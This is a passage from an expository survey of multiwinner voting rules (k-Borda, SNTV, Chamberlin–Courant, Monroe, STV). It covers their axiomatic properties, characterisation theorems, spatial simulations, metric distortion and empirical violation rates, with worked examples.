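The three committees tie, since ℓ1-CC selects the lowest sum. Now the first voter moves c up from third place to second, past x₁. The sum for {a, c} stays the same, because a still represents her. In {b, c} her representative is c, who has moved up one place, so the sum falls to 10 and {b, c} becomes the only winner. c is still on a winning committee, but {a, c} no longer wins, even though c did not pass the other member, a. The first voter has also removed her own favourite, a, from every winning committee.

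The failure also occurs without a tie. Suppose the electorate consists of two copies of the six ballots and two more voters, one with a, c, b in the top three places and one with c, a, b. Then {a, c} wins alone by one point. If both copies of the first voter move c up, {b, c} wins alone, also by one point.

In *Committee Scoring Rules*, Faliszewski and colleagues consider non-crossing monotonicity natural when the aim is individual excellence. If every member was good enough for a shortlist and one improves without hurting the others, all of them should still be good enough. The argument is much weaker for a film selection, because once the first passenger likes film c nearly as much as film a, losing film a matters less to her, and the airline can use its place for a film that someone else wants.

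ℓ1-CC does satisfy a version that fits its purpose, which Faliszewski and colleagues call top-member monotonicity. If the member who rises is the voter's representative, the same committee keeps winning. A one-place rise then gives that committee a point, and no other committee can gain more.

### Merging two electorates

Suppose two towns vote separately on the same candidates, each for a committee of k, and then merge to elect a single committee of k. Consistency requires that if at least one committee wins in both towns, the winners in the merged electorate are exactly the committees that win in both.

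Suppose the committee has two seats. In Town 1, three voters rank a, c, d, b and one ranks b, c, d, a. In Town 2, three voters rank b, c, d, a and one ranks a, c, d, b.

| Rule | Town 1 | Town 2 | Merged electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| k-Borda | {a, c} | {b, c} | {a, c} and {b, c} tie |
| ℓ1-CC | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| Greedy-CC | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, c} and {b, c} tie |

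Greedy-CC violates consistency here. In each town it picks the local favourite first, but in the merged electorate it picks c first, because c has the highest Borda score. Consistency does not constrain k-Borda in this example, because no committee wins in both towns.

All committee scoring rules are consistent because a committee's score in the merged electorate is the sum of its scores in the two towns. If a committee has the highest score in both towns, it also has the highest sum. Any committee that scores below it in either town has a lower sum, so only committees that win in both towns can tie with it after the merger.

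Homogeneity requires that the result stay the same if every voter is copied the same number of times. Copying each ballot t times multiplies every committee's score by t, so the committees stay in the same order. Homogeneity also follows from consistency, since one can merge an electorate with its own copies.

Monroe's rule violates both conditions. It fails homogeneity only when the number of seats does not divide the number of voters. For example, if there are two seats, two voters rank the candidates a > b > d > c, and a third ranks them c > b > d > a, the rule elects {a, c} and each voter is represented by her favourite. If each ballot is duplicated, each member must represent three of the six voters, so a can no longer represent all four voters who rank a first, and {a, b} ties with {a, c}.

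Monroe's rule fails consistency because merging two electorates can change which voters each committee member represents. Suppose three voters in Town 1 rank a, c, d, e, b and one ranks b, e, c, d, a. In Town 2, two voters rank a, b, c, d, e, one ranks c, d, b, e, a and one ranks b, c, d, e, a. Monroe's rule elects {a, c} in each town, but {a, b} in the merged electorate, by 29 points to 28. In Town 1, a has three supporters but may represent only two of them, and the third prefers c, her second choice, to b, her last. After the merger, a may represent four of the five voters who rank a first. The one left over can come from Town 2, where a's supporters rank b second.

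Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, argue that a rule without consistency treats large and small societies differently, which would be hard to justify. But supporters of Monroe's rule can reasonably reply that merging two towns creates new ways to form equal districts, so the best committee may change even if both towns chose the same one.

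### What characterises committee scoring rules

A characterisation theorem identifies properties that together hold for one rule or family of rules and for no others. In the 1970s, Smith and Young independently proved such theorems for single-winner scoring rules. Skowron and colleagues extended the result to committees. They treat a voting rule as a way of ranking all committees of size k, rather than only picking the best. They prove that a rule of this kind is a committee scoring rule if and only if it has the following properties:

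- Symmetry: the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, which combines anonymity and neutrality.
- Consistency: if two electorates both rank committee S at least as high as committee T, so does the merged electorate. If one of them ranks S strictly higher, the merged electorate does too.
- Continuity: if an electorate ranks S above T, then enough copies of it will outweigh any other electorate that disagrees.
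- Committee dominance: S ranks at least as high as T if every voter can pair the members of S with the members of T so that she likes each member of S at least as much as that member's partner. Different voters may form different pairs.

Consistency is stronger here than in the two-town example because it also applies to committees that have no chance of winning. Committee dominance is a form of the Pareto principle and is already part of the definition of a committee scoring rule.

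Continuity excludes rules under which a single ballot can outweigh any number of others. One such rule is SNTV with ties broken by total Borda score, which guarantees that a unanimous top k wins. Suppose there are two seats and a million voters rank a, b, c, d. SNTV ties all pairs that include a, and the tie-break selects {a, b}. If one more voter ranks d first, {a, d} has one more first place than {a, b} and wins, however many others rank a, b, c, d. Plain SNTV also elects {a, d} after the extra ballot, but it satisfies continuity because the million voters alone leave {a, b} and {a, d} tied.

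Young's method of proof does not carry over to committees, because two committees can overlap. With single candidates, renaming can turn any pair into any other pair, so a neutral rule must treat all pairs alike. But no renaming turns {a, b} and {a, c}, which share a member, into {a, b} and {c, d}, which do not. Skowron and colleagues therefore begin with a wider family of rules that only compare committees two at a time, and whose comparisons may form cycles, as majority votes sometimes do. They show that under symmetry, consistency and continuity, each ballot must contribute a fixed number of points to every such comparison. They then add committee dominance and the requirement that the comparisons form a ranking, and obtain the committee scoring rules.

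The theorem excludes STV, Monroe's rule, ℓmin-CC and Greedy-CC because they all fail consistency. Anyone who wants one of those rules must give up consistency, as the supporter of Monroe's rule did above. SNTV, k-Borda and ℓ1-CC satisfy every condition, so the theorem doesn't decide between them.

The theorem covers rules that rank all committees, but an election only has to produce the winners. Elkind and colleagues did not know how to extend Young's theorem, which covers rules that return only winners, to committees. For approval ballots, Lackner's *Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules* (2021) partially characterises scoring rules that return only winning committees.

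### Debord's theorem for k-Borda

Debord proved in 1992 that k-Borda is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. Consistency here is the version for winning committees. Faithfulness requires that if there is only one voter, her top k candidates win. Cancellation requires all committees to tie if, for every pair of candidates, as many voters prefer one as prefer the other. Skowron and colleagues knew of no other theorem that characterised a multiwinner rule without first restricting the choice to a family of rules.

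SNTV and ℓ1-CC fail faithfulness when there are two or more seats, because with a single voter, any committee containing that voter's first choice gets the highest score. They also fail cancellation. Suppose there are two seats and two voters, one ranking a, b, c and the other c, b, a. Every candidate has 2 Borda points, so k-Borda ties all three pairs, but SNTV and ℓ1-CC elect {a, c}, which contains both voters' favourites.

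Whether opposite ballots should cancel depends on the purpose of the committee. If two judges rank the applicants in opposite orders, their ballots together provide no evidence that any applicant is better than another. But an airline with room for two films has a clear reason to show both favourites when two passengers rank the films in opposite orders. Debord's theorem is therefore a good argument for using k-Borda to choose a shortlist, but a poor one for using it to choose films or a parliament.

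Cancellation and consistency together imply that the result depends only on the majority margins, where the margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Suppose electorates P and Q have the same margins, and let R consist of P's ballots turned upside down. Then every margin is zero in both P + R and Q + R, so by cancellation all committees tie in each. By consistency, adding an electorate in which all committees tie cannot change the winners. So P + Q + R has the same winners as P, because all committees tie in Q + R, and the same winners as Q, because all committees tie in P + R. P and Q therefore have the same winners. Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, use the same kind of step for a related rule, which elects all candidates with above-average Borda scores.

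k-Borda can be computed from the margins alone, since a candidate's Borda score is half the sum of her margins plus n(m − 1)/2, which is the same for all candidates. ℓ1-CC requires more information, because the margins do not show which voters already have a good representative.

Brandl and Peters also mention another way to define k-Borda. A committee gets one point from a voter for each pair of a member and an outsider in which she prefers the member, and the rule elects the committee with the most points. In the twelve-voter election, each voter compares four such pairs, so a committee can get at most 48 points. The k-Borda committee {a, c} gets 34, and {a, b} gets 31.

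*Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) shows that Debord's theorem can also cover ballots that are not complete rankings. This suggests a third way to score unranked candidates, besides the pessimistic and optimistic models. Brandl and Peters give a candidate one point for each candidate the voter ranks below it, subtract one for each she ranks above it, and ignore ties. If a voter ranks l candidates and leaves the others tied at the bottom, each unranked candidate gets the equivalent of (m − l − 1)/2 ordinary Borda points, halfway between the scores under the other two models.

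### Families of rules and the properties that mark them

Faliszewski and colleagues ask which properties distinguish the families within the committee scoring rules.

| Family | What a voter's points depend on | Property | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | each member's position, scored the same way for every k | committee monotonicity | SNTV, k-Borda |
| Weakly separable | each member's position, perhaps scored differently for each k | non-crossing monotonicity | SNTV, k-Borda, Bloc |
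| Representation-focused | the representative's position | top-member monotonicity and narrow-top consistency | SNTV, ℓ1-CC |

Narrow-top consistency requires that if at most k candidates receive all the first places, they all win. It resembles the consensus committee property but does not require the first places to be split evenly.

The proof that non-crossing monotonicity makes a committee scoring rule weakly separable starts from an election in which every possible ranking occurs exactly once. By symmetry, all committees tie. Suppose one voter then moves a candidate up from position p to position p − 1. Under non-crossing monotonicity, every committee that includes this candidate but not the one just overtaken must still win. These committees must therefore all gain the same number of points, whoever their other members are. Because each step up has a fixed value, a committee's score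 is the sum of separate scores for its members. ℓ1-CC is not weakly separable, because a step up is worth one point if the candidate represents the voter and nothing otherwise.

For representation-focused rules, top-member monotonicity separates the representative's contribution from that of the other members. Narrow-top consistency then forces the other members' contribution to be constant. Otherwise, enough voters who cared about those members could keep out a candidate with only a few first places, even when at most k candidates were ranked first by anyone.

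Faliszewski and colleagues state in their theorem that every representation-focused rule satisfies narrow-top consistency, but this is true only if first place earns more points than second. Under k-approval CC, a committee gets one point from each voter who ranks at least one of its members in her top k. If there are two seats and everyone ranks a first and c second, {c, d} ties for the win even though it excludes a. This correction does not affect ℓ1-CC or SNTV, since both give first place more points than second.

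Top-k-counting rules score a committee using only the number of its members in each voter's top k. Bloc is the only nontrivial rule that is both top-k-counting and weakly separable, and k-approval CC is the only one that is both top-k-counting and representation-focused. All these families, like the q-HarmonicBorda rules, are OWA-based (for "ordered weighted average"), meaning that a list of points and a list of weights define each rule. Decomposable rules are more general, though they don't include every committee scoring rule. They can use a different list of points for a voter's best member, her second-best and so on. In the T-shirt shop, such a rule would suit customers who buy their favorite design on display if it is in their top 10%, and their second favorite as well if it is in their top 1%.

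SNTV is the only nondegenerate committee scoring rule that is both weakly separable and representation-focused, so it is the only one that satisfies both non-crossing monotonicity and narrow-top consistency. However, narrow-top consistency is a severe requirement, since it can force the election of a candidate whom one voter ranks first and all the others rank last.

Gassi and Steffen doubt that SNTV is the true extension of plurality voting to committees. They start from a 2008 theorem by Yeh, which characterises plurality by anonymity, neutrality, consistency, efficiency and the requirement that only first choices matter. For committees, they replace efficiency with k-efficiency and require that only the set of candidates in each voter's top k matters. Together with continuity, these conditions lead to a family of rules that includes Bloc and the Perfectionist rule, which gives a committee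 one point for each voter whose top k candidates are exactly its members. If five voters have the top pairs {a, b}, {b, c}, {b, c}, {a, d} and {a, e}, Bloc elects {a, b} and the Perfectionist rule elects {b, c}.

SNTV fails the new condition on ballots because it distinguishes a voter's first choice from her second. That objection depends on how one extends "only first choices matter" to committees, since SNTV satisfies the original wording. SNTV also fails k-efficiency because it produces ties when all voters have the same ranking, and this objection is harder to dismiss.

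No comparable theorem singles out ℓ1-CC. The results of Faliszewski and colleagues give a reason to use a representation-focused rule, but no reason to use Borda points in it. Debord's conditions require Borda points for one seat, so ℓ1-CC would be the only representation-focused rule left if the points for each position had to stay the same for every committee size. But that requirement is a restriction on the formula, and a designer could accept Borda points for one seat and still prefer to give second place far fewer points when there are five seats.

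## Who is elected when voters and candidates are points on a map

Axioms cover every possible election, so they reveal little about typical ones. To see what a typical committee looks like, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019) scattered voters and candidates over a plane, ran the rules on the resulting rankings and plotted the winners' positions in *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*

### The model and the experiment

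In the two-dimensional spatial model, each voter and candidate has a position on two issues, such as taxation and immigration. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest, and the voting rule uses only these rankings.

Elkind and colleagues used four distributions: an even spread over a square with sides of length 6, an even spread over a disc, a bell-shaped cluster, and four smaller clusters to the left, right, top and bottom of the centre. They drew voters and candidates from the same distribution, which assumes that people who run for office resemble the electorate. For each distribution, they generated 10,000 elections with 200 voters, 200 candidates and 20 seats. They then divided the map into 14,400 cells and counted the winners from each.

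The model suits political opinions and many shortlists. It suits films less well, because people often like several kinds of film for different reasons and have no single favourite point on a map. Elkind and colleagues included film selection anyway, reasoning that a rule that does badly on a simple map is unlikely to do better when tastes are more complex.

In the combined pictures, k-Borda elected candidates close to the centre under all four distributions. SNTV's winners were spread almost exactly like the voters. ℓ1-CC's winners covered most of the map, but candidates in some bands won unusually often or unusually rarely.

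### Winners per quadrant

A picture that combines 10,000 elections can hide lopsided committees. Quinn and Duchin (2024), in *The group perspective on fairness in multi-winner voting rules*, tested a deliberately unreasonable rule that elects the top k candidates of one randomly chosen voter. Each committee clusters around that voter, but the voter can come from anywhere in the electorate, and over many elections the winners' positions looked much like those under far more proportional rules.

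Elkind and colleagues also checked single elections. They divided the map into four quadrants that meet at the centre, counted the winners in each, and computed the variance of the counts. The distributions are symmetric, so a representative committee should have about five members from each quadrant. Counts of 6, 5, 5 and 4 have a variance of 0.5, while counts of 8, 5, 4 and 3 have one of 3.5.

| Rule | Even spread over the square | Four clusters |
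|---|---|---|
| Monroe's rule | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| ℓ1-CC | 0.765 | 0.826 |
| STV | 0.994 | 1.043 |
| HarmonicBorda | 1.323 | 1.289 |
| SNTV | 3.292 | 2.787 |
| 20 candidates chosen at random | 3.75 | about 3.7 |
| k-Borda | 4.605 | 3.653 |
| Bloc | 17.789 | 9.663 |

We calculated the row for random candidates ourselves. Each of the 20 winners has a one in four chance of coming from a given quadrant, so the number of winners from that quadrant has a variance of 20 · ¼ · ¾ = 3.75. Even a rule that gave each quadrant seats in exact proportion to its voters, fractions included, would have an average variance of about 0.4 on the square, because the 200 voters are unevenly spread in any one election.

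SNTV is thus only slightly more balanced than a random draw, and its variance on the square is more than four times that of ℓ1-CC. With as many candidates as voters, the average candidate has exactly one first place, so a few votes decide who wins. The winners tend to be where there happen to be many voters and few rivals. Those spots change between elections and even out over 10,000 elections, so the combined picture looks very representative, but a parliament is the result of only one election. The solid coalitions property helps little here because it guarantees seats only to candidates with at least ten first places.

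k-Borda's variance is even higher than that of a random draw, for a different reason. The 20 candidates nearest the centre of the square would fit in a disc with a radius of about 1.1, and the quadrants meet in the middle of that disc. If the cluster of winners lies slightly to one side, several of them end up in the same quadrant. Elkind and colleagues do not count this against the rule, because the measure ignores how close the winners are to the centre. For a shortlist, k-Borda was their first choice. It elects similar candidates with broad support, whom no voter ranks near the bottom. As a parliament, the same committee would have nobody from the outer parts of the map.

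There can also be few voters at the centre. Quinn and Duchin ran elections with 100 voters in two separate blocs of equal size, 20 candidates spread evenly over a square, and four seats. k-Borda mostly elected candidates from between the blocs. It did extremely well on the total distance from all voters to all four winners. Quinn and Duchin also compared each bloc's distance to its fair share of the winners (the nearest two) with its distance to the best candidates it could have had. By that measure, k-Borda served both blocs very badly, while STV and Monroe's rule served both well.

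### Why ℓ1-CC prefers some places to others

On the square and the disc, ℓ1-CC elects candidates unusually often from a band near the edge, though not right at it. Elkind and colleagues give two reasons. First, candidates near the edge have fewer rivals than those in the middle but also fewer voters nearby, so the best place is a little way in from the edge. Second, ℓ1-CC rarely elects two candidates who are close together, because the second adds few points, so a band with many winners has a band with few next to it. In the map with four clusters, candidates at the cluster centres win often, while those just outside the centres rarely win.

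A one-dimensional case, which we calculated ourselves, shows the pattern clearly. Suppose a very large number of voters and candidates are spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1, and there are three seats. By symmetry, one member stands in the middle. Let the other two stand at a distance y from the ends of the street and s from the middle, so that y + s = ½. As a share of all candidates, the average number whom a voter prefers to her representative is then

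(3/2)y² + s².

This is lowest when y = 0.2, so the members stand at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A candidate at 0.35 has as many voters around her as one at 0.2 but almost never wins.

If ℓ1-CC minimised distance instead of positions in rankings, the outer members would be slightly closer to the ends of the street, at 1/6 and 5/6. The positions differ because a voter at either end has candidates on only one side, so she ranks a candidate at a given distance higher than a voter in the middle would rank one at the same distance.

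With real samples of voters and candidates, chance blurs these positions. The blur matters less when the members are far apart, as they are in smaller committees, where Elkind and colleagues found clearer bands. On the disc, ten-member committees produced two distinct rings. The bands were much stronger under Greedy-CC than under ℓ1-CC, because Greedy-CC always starts with a candidate near the centre.

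Every ℓ1-CC committee that Elkind and colleagues looked at seemed diverse, so the bands do little harm to voters. But the bands do affect candidates, whose chances depend on their distance from the edge or from a cluster as well as on their support. This effect matters more when the candidates are politicians than when they are films.

### When candidates and voters stand in different places

Monroe's rule and ℓ1-CC produced very similar pictures in these experiments, although only Monroe's rule requires each member to represent exactly ten voters. Under ℓ1-CC, about 80% of the members represented between 7 and 13 voters each.

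Elkind and colleagues then spread the candidates over one square and the voters over another, shifted up and to the right so that only a quarter of each square overlapped the other. This setup is unrealistic, but it shows how the rules differ. Monroe's rule and STV elected more members from the upper right corner of the candidates' square, the corner nearest to most of the voters. ℓ1-CC and SNTV elected members spread more evenly across the whole overlap. k-Borda concentrated its winners in a smaller area, skewed towards the centre of the voters' square.

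This is probably because a quarter of the voters, about 50 people, are diagonally beyond that corner, and the corner is the nearest place with any candidates. Monroe's rule requires five members to represent 50 voters, which favors electing several candidates there. Under ℓ1-CC, one well-placed member can represent them all, and the other seats are more useful elsewhere. Elkind and colleagues take the result as further evidence that ℓ1-CC is suited to selecting films.

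### Rules between k-Borda and ℓ1-CC

An employer who wants a strong but varied shortlist may find k-Borda's cluster too narrow and ℓ1-CC's spread too wide. *Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2017) studies three families of compromises between the two rules. All three start from the Borda points b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ bₖ that a voter gives the committee's members, but they differ in how much weight they give to the points after b₁.

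- t-Borda adds up the points of the voter's t favourite members and ignores the rest.
- q-HarmonicBorda, as described earlier, weights the voter's t-th favourite member by 1/t^q. With q = 1, the rule is simply called HarmonicBorda.
- ℓp-Borda gives the committee (b₁ᵖ + b₂ᵖ + … + bₖᵖ)^(1/p) points. With p = 1 this is k-Borda, and as p grows the largest term dominates and the rule approaches ℓ1-CC.

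ℓ1-Borda is another name for k-Borda and is a different rule from ℓ1-CC, despite the similar names. In ℓp-Borda, the norm combines the Borda scores that one voter gives the committee members, while in ℓ1-CC it combines the dissatisfactions of different voters.

Suppose a voter gives three committee members 9, 6 and 2 points. She then contributes 17 points under k-Borda, 15 under 2-Borda, about 12.7 under HarmonicBorda, 11 under ℓ2-Borda and 9 under ℓ1-CC.

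Faliszewski and colleagues generated 5,000 elections on the square for each of many values of t, q and p, again with 200 voters, 200 candidates and 20 seats. Finding the best committee is hard for nearly all these rules, so they used a random search, which came very close to the true winners in the cases they could check. To compare two pictures, they calculated how far the winners in the first would have to move to turn it into the second.

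As t-Borda and ℓp-Borda move from k-Borda towards ℓ1-CC, both pass through a stage at which the centre has fewer winners than the ring around it, as it does under Bloc. The picture for ℓp-Borda resembles k-Borda's up to p = 4, changes abruptly to resemble Bloc's from p = 5 to p = 17, and then gradually approaches ℓ1-CC's. The likeness to Bloc holds only when the elections are combined into one picture. In each single election, the winners under t-Borda and ℓp-Borda are spread around the ring, whereas Bloc's committees are extremely lopsided, with a variance of 17.8 that corresponds to counts of roughly 12, 4, 3 and 1.

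q-HarmonicBorda never thins out the centre, which makes it the more predictable compromise. With q = 1, Elkind and colleagues found that it covers the central part of the map fairly evenly and leaves out candidates with extreme positions. They considered it promising for film selection and perhaps even for parliaments. (In the first version of their paper they had mistakenly attributed these results to another rule.) The simulated party elections of Boratyn and Stolicki count against using it for parliaments. When there were few parties, HarmonicBorda could be even less proportional than Bloc, though it was still more proportional than k-Borda.

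These rules also settle many ties. Faliszewski and colleagues generated 30,000 elections with ten voters, ten candidates and four seats, in which every ranking was equally likely. On average, 2.1 committees tied under ℓ1-CC, and in one election 28 did. With q = 5, q-HarmonicBorda almost never produced a tie. In any election, once q is large enough, the q-HarmonicBorda winners are among the ℓ1-CC winners, and the small weights on members below each voter's favorite on the committee determine which of them win. If every voter ranks a, b, c, d and there are two seats, all pairs containing a tie under ℓ1-CC, but q-HarmonicBorda elects {a, b} for every q.

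A very small positive q breaks k-Borda's ties in favour of diversity. With the two opposite ballots from earlier (a, b, c and c, b, a), any q above zero makes {a, c} the only winning committee, so each voter gets her favourite.

### What rankings do not reveal about distance

On a map, a committee can be judged by the total distance from each voter to the nearest committee member. Metric distortion is the standard measure of how well a rule does on this criterion using only the rankings. For one map, the ratio is the elected committee's total distance divided by the lowest total that any committee of the same size could achieve. A rule's distortion is the worst such ratio over all possible maps.

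The best possible distortion for a rule that elects a single winner without using chance is 3. *The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting* (Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris, 2022) proves that with three or more seats, every rule that uses only rankings has unbounded distortion, even if it chooses at random. The smallest case of the paper's construction has four voters, four candidates and three seats.

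| Voter | Ranking | Position on map 1 | Position on map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | x₂, x₁, y₁, y₂ | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | y₁, y₂, x₂, x₁ | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | y₂, y₁, x₂, x₁ | 4 | 0 |

On both maps, each candidate is at the same point as the voter who ranks that candidate first. The rankings fit either map if voters can rank equally distant candidates in any order.

The rule must leave out one candidate. If it leaves out y₁ or y₂ and map 1 is the true one, voter 3 or voter 4 is 1 unit away from the nearest member. The committee {x₁, y₁, y₂} would have put a member exactly where each voter stands, for a total distance of zero. If the rule leaves out x₁ or x₂, the same problem arises on map 2, where {x₁, x₂, y₁} would have achieved zero. In both cases the rule's total distance is positive and the best possible total is zero, so the ratio between them has no upper bound.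 The argument still works if the voters at 0 are a tiny distance apart, though the ratio is then very large rather than infinite.

The ballots show two camps of two, but not which camp is divided and which is made up of near-identical people. ℓ1-CC gives all four possible committees 11 points, and SNTV also ties them. k-Borda elects x₂ and y₁, and x₁ and y₂ tie for the last seat. So under all three rules, the tie-break decides whether one voter ends up far from every committee member.

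The result depends on counting only the nearest member. With two seats, the best possible distortion grows in proportion to the number of voters. If a voter instead cares about her distance to a member past the halfway point of the committee, ordered from nearest to farthest, a distortion of 3 is possible again. Caragiannis and colleagues give the example of a parliament that decides by majority vote, where a voter may want more than half of the members close to her. A distortion of 3 is also possible if voters care about the total distance to all members. Rankings are therefore least informative for the purpose of ℓ1-CC, which is to give each voter one member who suits her.

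One remedy is to ask for some distances. For voters and candidates on a line, Fotakis, Gourvès and Patsilinakos (2024), in *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences*, prove that k − 3 such questions are too few for any rule that does not use chance. With at most 6k − 15 questions, they keep the distortion below 5 times the number of voters, and with a number of questions proportional to k log n, they make it constant. Pulyassary and Swamy (2025), in *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election*, drop the restriction to a line and show that, when the voters are themselves the candidates, a number of questions per voter proportional to log k · log n is enough for constant distortion. But people find it much easier to rank candidates than to give their distances as numbers.

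Another remedy is to judge a committee as if it had fewer seats, as Kalayci, Kempe and Kher (2024) do in *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection*. If the Expanding Approvals Rule, which uses only rankings, elects a committee of 20 and it is judged as if it had ten seats, the average distance from any group of voters to its share of the members is at most about 14.4 times the best possible.

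Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, compares the committee with the best single candidate, c. Suppose at most a share α of the voters prefer c to every member. Each of the other voters is at least as close to some member as to c, so the distance from c to the nearest member is at most twice that voter's distance to c. A voter who prefers c is no farther from a member than their distance to c plus the distance from c to its nearest member. Adding these bounds over all voters shows that their total distance to their nearest members is at most (1 + α)/(1 − α) times their total distance to c.

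Earlier work had shown that there is always a committee of five for which α is at most 0.465 for every outside candidate, which gives a ratio of at most 2.74. This is only slightly better than the ratio of 3 achievable with one winner, despite the four extra seats. ℓ1-CC need not elect such a committee, because it can leave out a candidate whom a large majority prefers to every member, as it did in the earlier ten-voter election.

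## How often the rules disagree and break the properties

Caiata and colleagues ran common voting rules on generated elections to count how often each rule violates the properties, which a counterexample cannot show. Each election had 50 voters and five, six or seven candidates, and the committee ranged from one seat to one fewer than the number of candidates. For each combination of candidate number and committee size, they drew 25,000 elections from each of 16 models of voters' preferences. One model makes all rankings equally likely, another gives all voters the same ranking, and eight place voters and candidates in a space with three or ten dimensions.

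They checked each winning committee against 13 properties. A rule's violation rate is

(1 / (number of properties × number of elections)) · Σ violations,

where the sum counts every case in which the committee breaks a property. A rate of 0.1 means that the average committee breaks 1.3 of the 13. A property that demands nothing in a particular election counts as satisfied.

### Condorcet committees and local stability

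A committee is a Condorcet committee if each member beats every candidate outside it in a head-to-head majority vote. If the committee has only one seat, its member is called the Condorcet winner. A rule has the Condorcet property if it elects a Condorcet committee whenever one exists.

Often no Condorcet committee exists. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) describes an election with 145 voters and five candidates in which b beats every other candidate and a loses to every other candidate, while c beats d, d beats e and e beats c. There is a Condorcet committee for one seat, {b}, and for four, {b, c, d, e}, but not for two or three. SNTV elects a for every committee size because a has the most first places (50), although the other 95 voters all rank a last.

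The Condorcet property favours majorities. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* gives the example of 1,000 voters who elect 10 of 20 candidates. If 501 voters share one ranking and 499 have the reverse ranking, the majority's top 10 form the only Condorcet committee.

Local stability protects minorities. A committee is locally stable if no group of n/k or more voters all prefer the same outsider to every member. This is more demanding than the solid coalitions property, because the voters in such a group need not rank the outsider first.

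A locally stable committee may not exist either. In an example from *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, 20 voters elect five of eight candidates, so four voters are enough to object. Four voters rank a first and b second, and four rank b first and a second, so a stable committee must include both. Six more voters rank x, y and z highest, two in each of the orders x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. If x is the only one of the three elected, four of these voters prefer z to every member. By symmetry, at least two of the three must win. The last six voters rank the other three candidates in the same pattern and also need two seats, so a stable committee would need at least six members.

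The two properties can also conflict. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, four rank c, b, a, and there are two seats. The Condorcet committee is {b, c}, because four of the seven voters prefer both b and c to a. The other three prefer a to both members. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* adopts a slightly lower threshold for objecting, more than n/(k + 1) voters, and these three meet it. k-Borda elects {b, c}, while SNTV and ℓ1-CC elect {a, c}.

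### The violation rates

These are the rates for seven candidates, averaged over all committee sizes and models. The last column shows committees chosen at random.

| Property | k-Borda | SNTV | Approval-based CC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid coalitions | 0.031 | 0 | 0.232 | 0.252 |
| Dummett's condition | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.308 | 0.326 |
| Local stability | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.301 | 0.419 |
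| Condorcet committee | 0.125 | 0.619 | 0.756 | 0.845 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.021 | 0.099 | 0.195 | 0.237 |

k-Borda has the lowest average of all the existing rules in the study. The best possible committee in each election would give a rate of 0.009, and a neural network that Caiata and colleagues trained to avoid violations reached 0.017. They also searched for better points than Borda's, but the gains were small. With three seats, for example, the rate fell from 0.022 to 0.018.

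k-Borda does well on properties that protect minorities. Caiata and colleagues suggest that this is because candidates with broad individual support also tend to make up committees that represent voters well. The choice of models probably matters too, because k-Borda can shut out a minority when voters form blocs, and only one of the 16 models here, in which voters copy rankings already cast, seems likely to produce blocs often.

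### Approval ballots, alphabetical ties and equal weights

The study tested the k-approval CC rule introduced earlier, which it calls approval-based CC, and not ℓ1-CC. k-approval CC counts the voters with at least one committee member in their top k. If k is more than half the number of candidates, every possible committee includes someone from every voter's top k, so all committees tie. Caiata and colleagues break ties alphabetically.

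With seven candidates, this happens for four, five and six seats, half of the committee sizes in the average. The study also renames the candidates at random, so the alphabetical choice amounts to a random committee, and the rate of 0.195 partly measures random committees.

The study includes a variant of approval-based CC that breaks ties by the number of voters who approve at least two committee members, then three, and so on. Its violation rate is 0.061, lower than SNTV's. So whether SNTV violates the properties less often than approval-based CC depends on how CC breaks ties, and neither version's rate is an estimate for ℓ1-CC.

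Alphabetical tie-breaking hurts SNTV as well. When all voters have the same ranking, SNTV elects their shared favourite and fills the other seats alphabetically. SNTV breaks strong unanimity in 4.9% of elections, and we calculate that about 4.7 of those percentage points come from the model with identical rankings. k-Borda has no ties in that model.

The equal weights matter just as much. The Condorcet property accounts for nearly half of the average violation rate of both k-Borda and SNTV, although there is good reason to violate it when electing a parliament. If we average only solid coalitions, Dummett's condition and local stability, the order of the two rules reverses, with SNTV at 0.025 and k-Borda at 0.044. Over the seven properties that the study classes under individual excellence, k-Borda does better, with a rate of 0.021 against SNTV's 0.158.

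Some of the properties imply others, so one bad committee can count as several violations. For example, a rule that always elects the Condorcet committee has the fixed majority property and therefore strong unanimity. Caiata and colleagues mistakenly list strong unanimity as a consequence of local stability too. If every voter ranks a, b, c, d and there are two seats, {a, d} is locally stable because nobody prefers an outsider to a, but strong unanimity requires {a, b}. Their own results also contradict the claim, since SNTV breaks strong unanimity more often than local stability.

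The rules were also tested on the few suitable sets of real ballots that could be found: 15 with five candidates, 19 with six and 22 with seven. k-Borda's average violation rates were 0.015, 0.023 and 0.030, against 0.055, 0.030 and 0.086 for SNTV. But SNTV violated solid coalitions, Dummett's condition and local stability less often than k-Borda for all three numbers of candidates. This evidence is weak because there were so few elections, but it supports the view that the best rule depends on which properties one needs.

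### How far apart the committees are

Two rules can have similar violation rates and still elect different people. Caiata and colleagues' measure of the distance between two committees is equivalent to the number of members of one who are missing from the other, divided by the largest number that could be missing. With seven candidates and five seats, any two committees share at least three members, so at most two can be missing. A distance of 0 means the committees are identical, and 1 means they overlap as little as possible.

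| Pair of rules, seven candidates | Average distance |
|---|---|
| k-Borda and SNTV | 0.463 |
| k-Borda and approval-based CC | 0.600 |
| SNTV and approval-based CC | 0.588 |
| Any rule and a random committee | 0.714 |

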